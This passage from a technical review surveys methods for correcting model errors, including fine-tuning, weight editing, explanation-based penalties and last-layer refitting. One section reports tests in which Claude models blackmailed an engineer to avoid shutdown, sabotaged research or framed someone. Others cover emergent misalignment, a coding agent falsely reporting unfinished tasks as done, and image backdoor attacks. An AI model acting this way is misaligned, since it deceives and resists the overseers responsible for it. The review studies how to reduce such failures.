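$$\Delta \ell_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla\ell_a \cdot \nabla\ell_b$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase that example's loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, correcting $a$ also helps $b$, and this is how labels for tacos can fix a review about ribs. If they point in opposing directions, $b$ gets worse. Forgetting is the result when this happens to many inputs the model used to get right. Mixing in ordinary examples helps because their gradients then become part of the step.

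Kishore's experiment shows how severe forgetting can be. The base model, with 4.65 billion weights, answered 7 of 60 exam questions correctly (11.7 per cent). After LoRA training on error corrections, it answered 50 correctly (83.3 per cent), but its score on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 62.5 to 32.0 per cent, where guessing would give about 25. When a module adjusted the frozen model's output scores instead, the model answered only 32 exam questions correctly (53.3 per cent), but its MMLU score did not change.

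Both the module and LoRA leave the original weights frozen, so freezing does not explain why LoRA did more damage. The number of trained parameters does not explain it either, because the module had about five times as many as the LoRA matrices. The module's training included a KL penalty, while Kishore describes none for the LoRA run, which also trained for longer. Yet when Kishore cut the penalty to a tenth and changed other settings, the module's MMLU score stayed at 62.5. Another variant, which inserted the correction at the seventh layer instead of the output, scored 13 per cent on a small MMLU sample after DPO, although a still smaller check before DPO had found no such collapse. Preference training that acts deep inside the network, as it did in the LoRA run, may therefore be part of the problem. A LoRA run with the KL penalty and no DPO would help to separate these explanations.

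Malon and colleagues tested ways to prevent forgetting when only ten corrected examples are available. One of their models judged whether one sentence follows from another. It got every question wrong in a test set about conditional sentences, where, for example, "If it rains, the match is off" does not imply "The match is off". After training on ten corrected examples until it got them all right, the model answered the whole test set correctly, but its accuracy on the original task fell by 2.5 percentage points.

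In their own method, a program searches the original training data in random order until it finds 20 examples that the model got right before that first attempt and wrong after it. The program then restores the original weights and trains the model on these 20 examples together with the ten corrections, stopping once the model gets all 30 right.

| Training method | Accuracy on conditional sentences | Accuracy on original task | Time |
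|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0% | 83.8% | |
| Ten corrections only | 100% | 81.3% | 11 seconds |
| Ten corrections with a KL penalty | 100% | 82.5% | 15 seconds |
| Ten corrections and 20 newly broken examples | 100% | 84.1% | 25 seconds |
| Ten corrections mixed into all the original data | 46.8% | 83.5% | 3.5 hours |
| The same, with corrections as half of each batch | 92.0% | 83.6% | about 7 hours |

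Mixing the ten corrected examples in with hundreds of thousands of others did badly because the ten had almost no weight. Among the fast methods, searching for newly broken examples gave the best accuracy on the original task in 11 of 13 such test sets, while the KL penalty more often did best on the error itself. However, on a set of sentiment examples about whose opinion counts, the method raised accuracy from 61.6 to 77.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.5 to 88.5 per cent. Malon and colleagues caution that programs generated these test sets from templates, which makes each pattern easier to learn than most real errors would be.

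### Shortcuts that fit only the corrected examples

A model can also get the corrected examples right by memorising them, or by relying on a cue that happens to run through them all, without learning the intended pattern. Kishore's exam cannot rule this out, since all 60 questions appeared word for word in the training data. When Kishore added phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the questions, the LoRA model's score fell from 83.3 to 77.5 per cent and the module's from 53.3 to 43.3. Even those scores are weak evidence of performance on new questions, because the reworded ones are so close to the originals.

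In tests set in fictional workplaces, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to correct this directly. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

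The researchers then added instructions that led Claude to discuss its values and reasons in the training answers, and removed those instructions before training. The best version cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a dataset roughly three times as large cut it to about 1 per cent. But training on these test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Such training is therefore risky as well as limited, because the original test is no longer a good way to detect the problems that remain.

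A different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself has no chance to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits.

The quality of the answers must account for much of the gain, so the distance between the training data and the test cannot be the whole reason. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, close to where it started, even though the conversations were on the same subject. People wrote the principles and Claude wrote the examples. It would be useful to know whether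 a smaller set of answers by human experts would work as well.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) still reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is also evidence that retraining can generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to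 succeed with a trick that suits only one. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, which a developer who has just found a new error would lack.

### Correcting harmful examples or deleting them

Sometimes the error comes from bad examples in the fine-tuning data. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) found that correcting such examples worked better than deleting them. The experiment was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

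Epifano fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. In other runs, Epifano deleted a random share of the bad answers or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. Every run had the same number of training steps. An AI judge then rated each model's answers to 56 open-ended questions unrelated to the training material. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that the judge rated misaligned, averaged over three runs. The figure was 28.5 per cent when the training data was left unchanged.

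| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10 per cent could be due to chance, but those at 25 and 50 per cent are statistically significant. At the 25 per cent level, the model also scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher on new medical questions after correction than after deletion.

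These results are about partial deletion. After Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers, the remaining 5,137 made up 43 per cent of the smaller dataset. Correcting that quarter instead kept the dataset at its full size, so the same 5,137 made up 37.5 per cent. Deletion might still work if a developer could find every harmful example. In practice developers often cannot, and the corrected examples then help to counteract the ones they missed.

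Two further runs help explain why correction works. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without changing the advice left misalignment at 29.6 per cent, so new wording alone does not seem to help. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding as many correct answers to different medical questions gave 23.1 per cent, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding good medical answers of any kind. Correcting the answers to the original questions may reduce misalignment by a few more points, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two sets of runs.

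Epifano also tried corrective replay, which means briefly training an already faulty model on corrected examples. In the models with 28.5 per cent misalignment, 107 more training steps on 1,712 corrected answers reduced it to 2.4 per cent. Correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5 per cent. The same amount of ordinary conversation reduced it to 14.9 per cent, so even training on unrelated data undid part of the damage.

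The same 1,712 corrections had achieved only 19.5 per cent when they were part of the original mix. Training order probably explains much of the difference, since in replay the corrections come last and are not mixed with bad advice. For the same reason, the harmful tendency may still be there, and Epifano did not test whether it returns after more training or when a prompt resembles the original bad data. A language model wrote the corrections, but the dataset's own correct answers, written by another model, gave similar results at the 10 per cent level.

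### Small updates to a large agent model

Forgetting is a particular worry for large models that already work well, because they have many abilities that retraining could damage. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) tried to correct how Nemotron-3.5, NVIDIA's open model with 120 billion weights, behaves as a coding agent. It sometimes repeated a step that had already failed, or reported that a task was finished when it was not.

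The corrected examples came from a stronger model. Sandha and colleagues collected 1,590 of its successful attempts at 489 tasks, most of which show the agent exploring the code before changing it and running tests before submitting. They applied the supervised loss only to the agent's actions, such as the commands it issues, which were under 6 per cent of the tokens. For the written reasoning between actions they used a penalty related to KL. Let $R$ be the average difference between the old and new models' log-probabilities over all the reasoning in one attempt. The penalty is proportional to

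$$e^{R} - R - 1$$

which is zero when $R = 0$ and grows in both directions. Because $R$ is an average, changes that cancel out within an attempt go unpenalised.

An update this small can be mostly lost when it is merged into the model. Computers store weights with limited precision, so merging a LoRA update means rounding each weight to the nearest value the format allows. The typical change here was 1.5 per cent of the gap between neighbouring values, and about 97 per cent of the weights rounded back to their original values. Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the weights at every training step, so that the loss reflected the model that users would run.

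On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the original model scored 63.3 per cent in the researchers' own tests. A version trained with ordinary LoRA on the same data scored 63.5 after merging, and the version trained with rounding scored 69.1. That gain of 5.8 points over the original model is a fairer figure than the headline 8.4, which is measured against NVIDIA's published score of 60.7. No score on six tests of other abilities fell by more than half a point.

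Even 5.8 may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose which checkpoint to release by comparing four of them on part of the same benchmark. Checkpoints further from the original solved fewer tasks, which supports stopping early but also means that the choice of stopping point affected the score. The researchers also corrected a compressed version of the model, and picked that checkpoint without looking at any test results. It gained 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench compared with NVIDIA's published score and 3.8 on LiveBench, a broader benchmark, but lost 3.1 in LiveBench's research category.

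### Editing weights directly

Direct weight editing is meant to avoid a long training run. The developer identifies a rule in the network, such as what the model does when it detects snow, and calculates a change to one layer that rewrites that rule.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted a technique for editing image generators. They treat a layer as a memory that turns an incoming list of numbers, the key $k$, into an outgoing list, the value $v = Wk$. To make a classifier treat snowy roads like ordinary ones, they take a photograph of a police van on a road and paste snow texture over the road. The key $k^*$ comes from the snowy version, and the value $v^*$ is what the layer produces for the original. They then look for a change to $W$ of the form

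$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

that makes the layer turn $k^*$ into something close to $v^*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer receives from other images, and $\Lambda$ is the list of numbers to be found. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$W'k - Wk = \Lambda\,\big(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\big)$$

The quantity in brackets is close to zero when $k$ is unrelated to $k^*$, so an image without snow should be barely affected. An image of a different vehicle in snow should be affected in the same way as the image of the police van.

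The snow edit reduced errors on several kinds of vehicle and caused only three additional errors among 246 other test images containing snow. In a larger set of artificial tests, edits based on three examples from one class often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same examples corrected errors in the class they came from but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. However, this was a weak baseline because the fine-tuning used only the altered images, with no ordinary examples to limit the damage.

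*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) extended the technique by calculating which layer contributes most to the error, instead of always editing the same one. The program edits that layer, checks overall accuracy, and repeats the process until the error is small enough or the loss of accuracy reaches a set limit.

One test of the editing method used backdoors, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a small pattern in an image makes the model predict a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. Editing with a single pair of images, one with the pattern and one without, reduced this to 1.3 per cent and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images reduced it only to 13.2 per cent and lowered accuracy by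 about two points.

Their test on skin lesions is closer to a systematic error that might occur in a hospital. Some photographs of harmless lesions contained coloured patches, and the model had learned to treat the patches as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Its accuracy was 87.5 per cent on images with patches and 61.5 per cent on images without. People removed the patches from ten photographs by covering them with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Editing the model with the ten pairs of original and cleaned photographs changed the accuracies to 62.5 and 61.0 per cent, while fine-tuning on ten cleaned photographs left a gap of 21 points. The edit stopped the model from using the patches but did not improve its recognition of harmless lesions without them.

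Yang and colleagues explain that their method suits cases where the model already responds correctly to the clean version of an input. The edit then only redirects the corrupted version to that response, much as recombination relies on abilities the model already has. The method also requires a clean version of the input. An annotator can make one by painting over a coloured patch, but cleaning "The tacos were the bomb" requires deciding what the sentence means.

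Editing can make a model worse when the error has no clear location. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested three language models on school mathematics problems and then on the same problems with trivial changes, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one 29 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the model. To find where this happened, the researchers copied internal values from the successful attempt into the failed one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B but in none of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B.

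Han and colleagues then tried to repair Qwen with ROME, a method for editing facts in language models that is similar to the one for classifiers. Across 180 failures, the edits caused a net loss of two correct answers, and most of the edited outputs were malformed. Fine-tuning a few layers did better but recovered only 14 of Qwen's 195 failures and 25 of Llama's 222. The researchers conclude that it is hard to fix errors with local edits when the errors are spread through a network. However, they tried ROME only on Qwen, so it is unknown whether it would have worked on Llama, where the errors were easier to locate.

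## Training on annotated reasons as well as labels

When a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason, another correct label may do little to fix the problem. For example, when a radiologist confirms that a marked scan shows pneumonia, the detector that relied on hospitals' marks has already predicted this, so the loss is close to zero and training on the scan barely changes the weights. The label also doesn't count as evidence against using the mark, because the lung and the mark both predict it.

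More data from the same source may not help either. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records were accurate, but they reflected the better care that patients with asthma had received.

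People can supply the missing information by marking which parts of an input should or should not count.

### Penalising the use of marked regions

Ross and colleagues put these marks into the loss. Their method calculates the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each input value changed slightly. It then penalises large gradients wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant:

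$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's probability for that class. In the second term, the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked input value $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked values add nothing to the loss. The third term keeps the weights small, a common way to discourage overfitting. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

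Consider a scan with two pixels. The first is 1 if the lung is cloudy and −1 if clear, and the second is 1 if the hospital's mark is present and −1 if absent. The classifier calculates $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives pneumonia the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The annotator has marked the second pixel as irrelevant, and with two classes, the gradient in the penalty for that pixel is $w_2(1-2p)$. The table compares two classifiers on a scan that shows a cloudy lung and the mark, using $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$.

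| | Uses both pixels, weights (2, 2) | Uses only the lung, weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Prediction loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gradient at the marked pixel | −1.93 | 0 |
| Penalty for wrong reasons | 0.037 | 0 |
| Penalty for large weights | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Total loss | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Probability of pneumonia for a clear lung with the mark | 50% | 1.8% |

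Without the penalty for wrong reasons, the classifier that uses the mark would have a slightly lower loss, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Taking the logarithm helps because the gradient of the probability itself is only 0.035 at the marked pixel, so a penalty on that gradient would almost disappear when the model is confident.

Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to setting $\lambda_1$, because that data often contains the same misleading cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their test, setting it too high or too low by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

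Their main test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the square's shade depends on the digit, while in the test images it is random. A network that scored 96 per cent on the ordinary digits scored 55 per cent on this test. Training with the squares marked as irrelevant brought its score back to the level it reached on the ordinary digits.

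Only some examples need masks. On tiny coloured images, switching a network from one rule to another took about 1,000 masks, but only 50 when every training batch included masked examples.

### Correcting explanations in a loop

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) made marking part of a repeated exchange called explanatory interactive learning. In each round, a program selects an example, the model predicts its label, and an explanation tool highlights the parts that influenced the prediction. A person checks both and corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the highlighted parts are irrelevant, the person marks those parts. The model then retrains on the correction.

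Their explanation tool was LIME, which changes parts of an input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME works with any classifier, while input gradients require a differentiable one.

Uncertainty sampling can miss confident errors here too, and the explanations may then give a false impression of progress. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, showed this with artificial data containing 25 small clusters of red points among blue ones. The program selected points the classifier was unsure of, which lay around the red clusters it had already found. A person watching would have seen the predictions and explanations improve while the classifier confidently labelled other red clusters blue. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of the whole model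 and letting them choose the examples, but they tested this only with simulated users.

### Altered examples and SPIRE

Teso and Kersting add altered copies of the training example instead of penalising gradients. Each copy keeps the label but has something else, such as random pixels, in place of the marked part, so that this part no longer predicts the label. On a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, a network without corrections scored 48 per cent. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised the score to 82 per cent, and adding more raised it above the 85 per cent achieved with the gradient penalty.

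Editing training photographs to remove a misleading cue can introduce a new one. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a model that detected 86.6 per cent of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2 per cent in photographs without them. To correct this, one could cover the people with grey boxes and add the edited photographs to the training set, but if every photograph with a grey box contains a racket, the model can learn that grey boxes mean rackets.

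Their method, SPIRE, adds edited photographs in proportions that avoid this. Suppose a training set has 90 photographs with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. SPIRE adds 80 edited photographs to each of the two small groups, so that all four groups have 90. For each small group, it makes 40 of these by removing an object and 40 by adding one. Rackets are then equally common with and without people, and half of the photographs with something removed still contain a racket.

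SPIRE also requires less human judgement. It removes one kind of object at a time and counts how often the prediction changes. Removing people changed the prediction for tennis rackets 63 per cent of the time. A person then decides once whether that pattern is legitimate, instead of marking every photograph. However, SPIRE requires the location of the objects. The main experiments used COCO, a large photograph collection that already has outlines of its objects.

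The benefit varied widely. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model ranks images with an object above those without it, on a balanced mix of photographs where the misleading object did not help. On COCO, where SPIRE had to correct 29 patterns at once, the score rose only from 46.2 to 47.3. On a task of telling runways from streets, where the model relied on aeroplanes, it rose from 48.9 to 83.2. Performance on the original mix of photographs fell slightly in both cases.

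### Naming concepts instead of marking images

Drawing a mask for each image is slow, and a mask applies only to that image. Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, collected written concepts instead. For their method, AACA, they showed crowd workers 240 images with the regions that had influenced the model. The workers wrote down a concept that had misled the model and one it should have used. For an art studio that the model had classified as a museum, the misleading concept was "leather bag" and the correct one was "camera". A text-to-image model then generated pictures of art studios containing cameras, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the original data and a selection of the new pictures.

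On 12 types of indoor scene, adding 1,500 selected pictures raised accuracy from 86.75 to 89.92 per cent. Adding 1,500 unselected generated pictures lowered it slightly, to 86.44 per cent. When GPT-4 rather than people suggested the concepts, accuracy reached 87.42 per cent at best, perhaps because the concepts were less specific.

The headline figure may overstate how much the human concepts contributed to the gain. Adding 1,500 images that the model was unsure of, without any concepts, gave 88.08 per cent. The 240 images also came from the validation set, so the workers' answers could have contained information about the kind of image used in the test. Many art studios contain no camera, and many places with cameras are not art studios, so using "camera" to generate pictures could replace one unreliable cue with another without the problem showing up in average accuracy.

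### Comparing the methods

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) describe such methods by how they select examples, explain predictions, obtain feedback and revise the model. They compare six methods on three datasets: Decoy MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches were a misleading cue. The table shows accuracy on test images where the cue was random or, for skin lesions, absent.

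| Method | How it uses the marks | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | Penalises input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | Penalises heat maps from a late layer | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | Penalises second-order gradients | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | Penalises a region's calculated contribution | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
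| HINT | Rewards use of relevant regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| CE | Adds altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Trained without the cue | | 98.8% | 89.1% | |

RRR, the method of Ross and colleagues, recovered all the lost accuracy on both artificial datasets. HINT did not improve accuracy on the clothing dataset, which suggests that rewarding a model for using the right features does not necessarily stop it from relying on the wrong ones. No method improved accuracy on skin lesions, and Yang and colleagues' weight edit had a similar result. Friedrich and colleagues found signs of other misleading cues in the skin photographs, such as dark corners, that nobody had marked.

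Two further tests help in choosing a method. In the first, the marks covered only half of each grey square. RRR still gained 19.6 points on digits, against 19.9 with full marks. Altered copies gained only 6.7 points instead of 20, because the copies still contained part of the square. In the second test, the marks covered a meaningless region. CDEP still gained 17.8 points on digits, almost as much as with correct marks, so its improvement there cannot be credited to the annotators. RRR also needed only a few dozen marked images, far fewer than altered copies did.

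### Whether the explanations can be trusted

All of these penalties assume that the explanation describes what the model does. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the misleading region each explanation tool highlighted. After RRR training on digits, input gradients highlighted none of the grey square, but LIME still highlighted 32 per cent of it, down from 60. LIME's figure was probably too high, since accuracy had fully recovered. On skin lesions, RRR-G reduced the highlighted share of the patches from 35 to 1 per cent in the heat maps it was trained to change, but only from 64 to 35 per cent in LIME's. Accuracy did not change, so it is hard to tell which measurement is right.

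Plumb and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. A map of influential pixels suggested that their model did not rely on the person in a photograph to detect a racket, but the model missed the racket once they removed the person. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) adds that explanations can assign opposite importance to the same feature in two inputs that look identical, which makes them an unreliable target for training. Removing the suspect object and checking whether the prediction changes is a better test, as long as the edit does not introduce a new cue.

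Better explanations can also accompany worse predictions. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of men and women from COCO and marked everything outside the person as irrelevant. They tried 22 versions of RRR, altered copies and a combination of the two. Only two beat the uncorrected model's accuracy of 74.6 per cent, and the better of them scored 75.4 per cent. The version whose highlighted regions overlapped most with the person scored 66.1 per cent.

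This drop is hard to interpret. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a model could lose accuracy simply by no longer using the background. Finding out whether the correction had worked would require a test set in which backgrounds are unrelated to gender.

### Errors that a mark cannot describe

The masks in that experiment covered the whole person, including clothes, so the penalty did not discourage the model from judging gender by clothing. A more careful annotator could mark the clothes, but some errors have no region to mark. For example, in "The tacos were the bomb", the word "bomb" makes the review positive, so marking it as irrelevant would remove the word the model needs to interpret correctly.

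A mask can only partly correct the asthma error. If an annotator marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop treating it as a sign of lower risk. But asthma should raise the estimated risk, and the mask can't encode the direction of a feature's effect.

Some methods collect fuller reasons. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe one for hate speech detection in which people explain how words work together. For example, an annotator can state that when "dumb" comes right before a hateful word, both words and their combination should count for more. An explanation like this could express what is wrong with the taco prediction, but writing one takes more skill. Another method, FIND, lets people switch off learned features instead of marking words.

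### Studies with real annotators

In the image experiments by Friedrich, Teso and Satriani and their colleagues, a program rather than a person corrected the explanations by supplying marks from known locations. Real annotators were more common in work on text. Of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, ten used real participants, four simulated them and one did not report which.

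In one of the ten studies, researchers showed crowd workers explanations for ten predictions by a topic classifier and asked which highlighted words should not matter. They then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier did better on new kinds of text after each of three such rounds. Other studies in the survey found that people tend to correct the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and that they are poor at adjusting numerical weights. If these findings are right, a method that tolerates incomplete annotations, as RRR did, is safer than one that needs complete annotations.

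Explanations seem to help people notice when a model relies on the wrong reasons. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same predictions with and without explanations. Without explanations, 35 per cent believed the model had learned the right rule. When the explanations highlighted the wrong pixels, this fell to 12 per cent. But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that explanations of poor models reduce users' trust and increase their frustration, especially when they have no way to give corrections. Evidence is mixed on whether giving corrections restores trust.

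The largest recent study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the order in which people see errors affects their corrections. It recruited 713 people to check a fictitious face detector. Each blurred photograph had a box showing where the detector had supposedly found a face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether most of the errors came early or late. However, the task required no expertise, and participants could not change the size of the box. Finding a misleading cue in an X-ray is harder. The study also did not retrain a model, so it does not show how much such corrections would improve one.

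## Refitting only the final layer

Training on marked reasons changes the features a network learns, which is unnecessary when the network has already learned the right feature but gives it too little weight. A developer can then keep the features and refit only the final layer, which weights them. This requires group labels, such as "waterbird on land", for a small set of examples.

### Deep feature reweighting

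The best-known version of this is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way, ignoring the groups.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last one away.
3. Fit a new final layer on a small set of examples that contains equal numbers from each group.

In the balanced set, half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. With two labels, coded as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the third step is an ordinary logistic regression on the frozen features $h_j(x)$:

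$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i\left(\sum_j w_j h_j(x_i)+b\right)}\Big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The last term sets many of the weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are few examples relative to the number of features. To balance the groups, Kirichenko and colleagues keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others. Since this discards data, they repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the weights. They also use examples that the network has not trained on, because reusing the training data gave worse results.

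DFR trains weights, as retraining does, but like recombination it cannot add a feature. In ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million weights, it sets only 2,048 feature weights and an offset. DFR uses the labels to calculate a separate weight for every feature, whereas other methods reweight whole prediction heads or let people disable features by hand.

### A worked example with two features

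Suppose a classifier has two features, each of which votes for one of two equally common labels. The real feature votes correctly 90 per cent of the time. The spurious one is correct 95 per cent of the time in the training data but only 50 per cent of the time in the balanced set. Given the label, the two features are independent, so the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

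$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 \qquad \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} = 0$$

Ordinary training gives the real feature a weight of 2.20 and the spurious one 2.94. The larger weight determines the prediction when the two features point to different classes, so the classifier gets every example wrong in the groups where the spurious feature is misleading. Refitting on the balanced set leaves the real feature's weight at 2.20 and reduces the spurious feature's weight to zero.

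| | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the real feature | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Weight of the spurious feature | 2.94 | 0 |
| Accuracy where the spurious feature is right | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy where it is wrong (the worst groups) | 0% | 90% |
| Average accuracy on the training mix | 95% | 90% |
| Average accuracy on the balanced mix | 50% | 90% |

The original weights were the better choice by the standard of ordinary training, since they gave higher average accuracy on the training mix. Before refitting, the classifier's accuracy equals the share of inputs on which the spurious feature predicts the correct label. Refitting therefore raises average accuracy if that share is below 90 per cent where the model is used, and lowers it if the share is higher. A developer might still accept a lower average to avoid failing one group completely.

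### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether networks trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds. They replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data, where the background matches the bird 95 per cent of the time, scored 93.7 per cent on its worst group. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent, so the backgrounds had barely hindered the first network from learning to recognise birds.

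Their other main benchmark used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious property, because about 94 per cent of the blond people are women. Blond men make up 1 per cent of the photographs and are the group that ordinarily trained models classify least accurately.

The table compares DFR with Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR used group labels only on the validation set. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

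| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

DFR matched a much more resource-intensive method but lost about four points of average accuracy. However, its final score depends on the features it starts from. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) applied DFR to features from a deliberately simple training run. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.0 to 81.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 41.6 to 85.1 per cent on CelebA. Both gains are larger than those in the original DFR results, but the final scores are lower.

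### Testing why refitting works

The two-feature example suggests that DFR works because balancing the groups removes the spurious correlation. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that worst-group accuracy could also improve when the refitting data was a held-out part of the training set, with the same imbalance between groups. They called this a "free lunch". If the effect were real, refitting would help even without balanced groups, and developers might not need group labels at all.

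Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so the average waterbird would have the features of a bird on water, and a final layer fitted to these averages would misclassify waterbirds on land. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so a final layer refitted on them might approach the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Earlier theory had linked that classifier to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

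To test the first part, they measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

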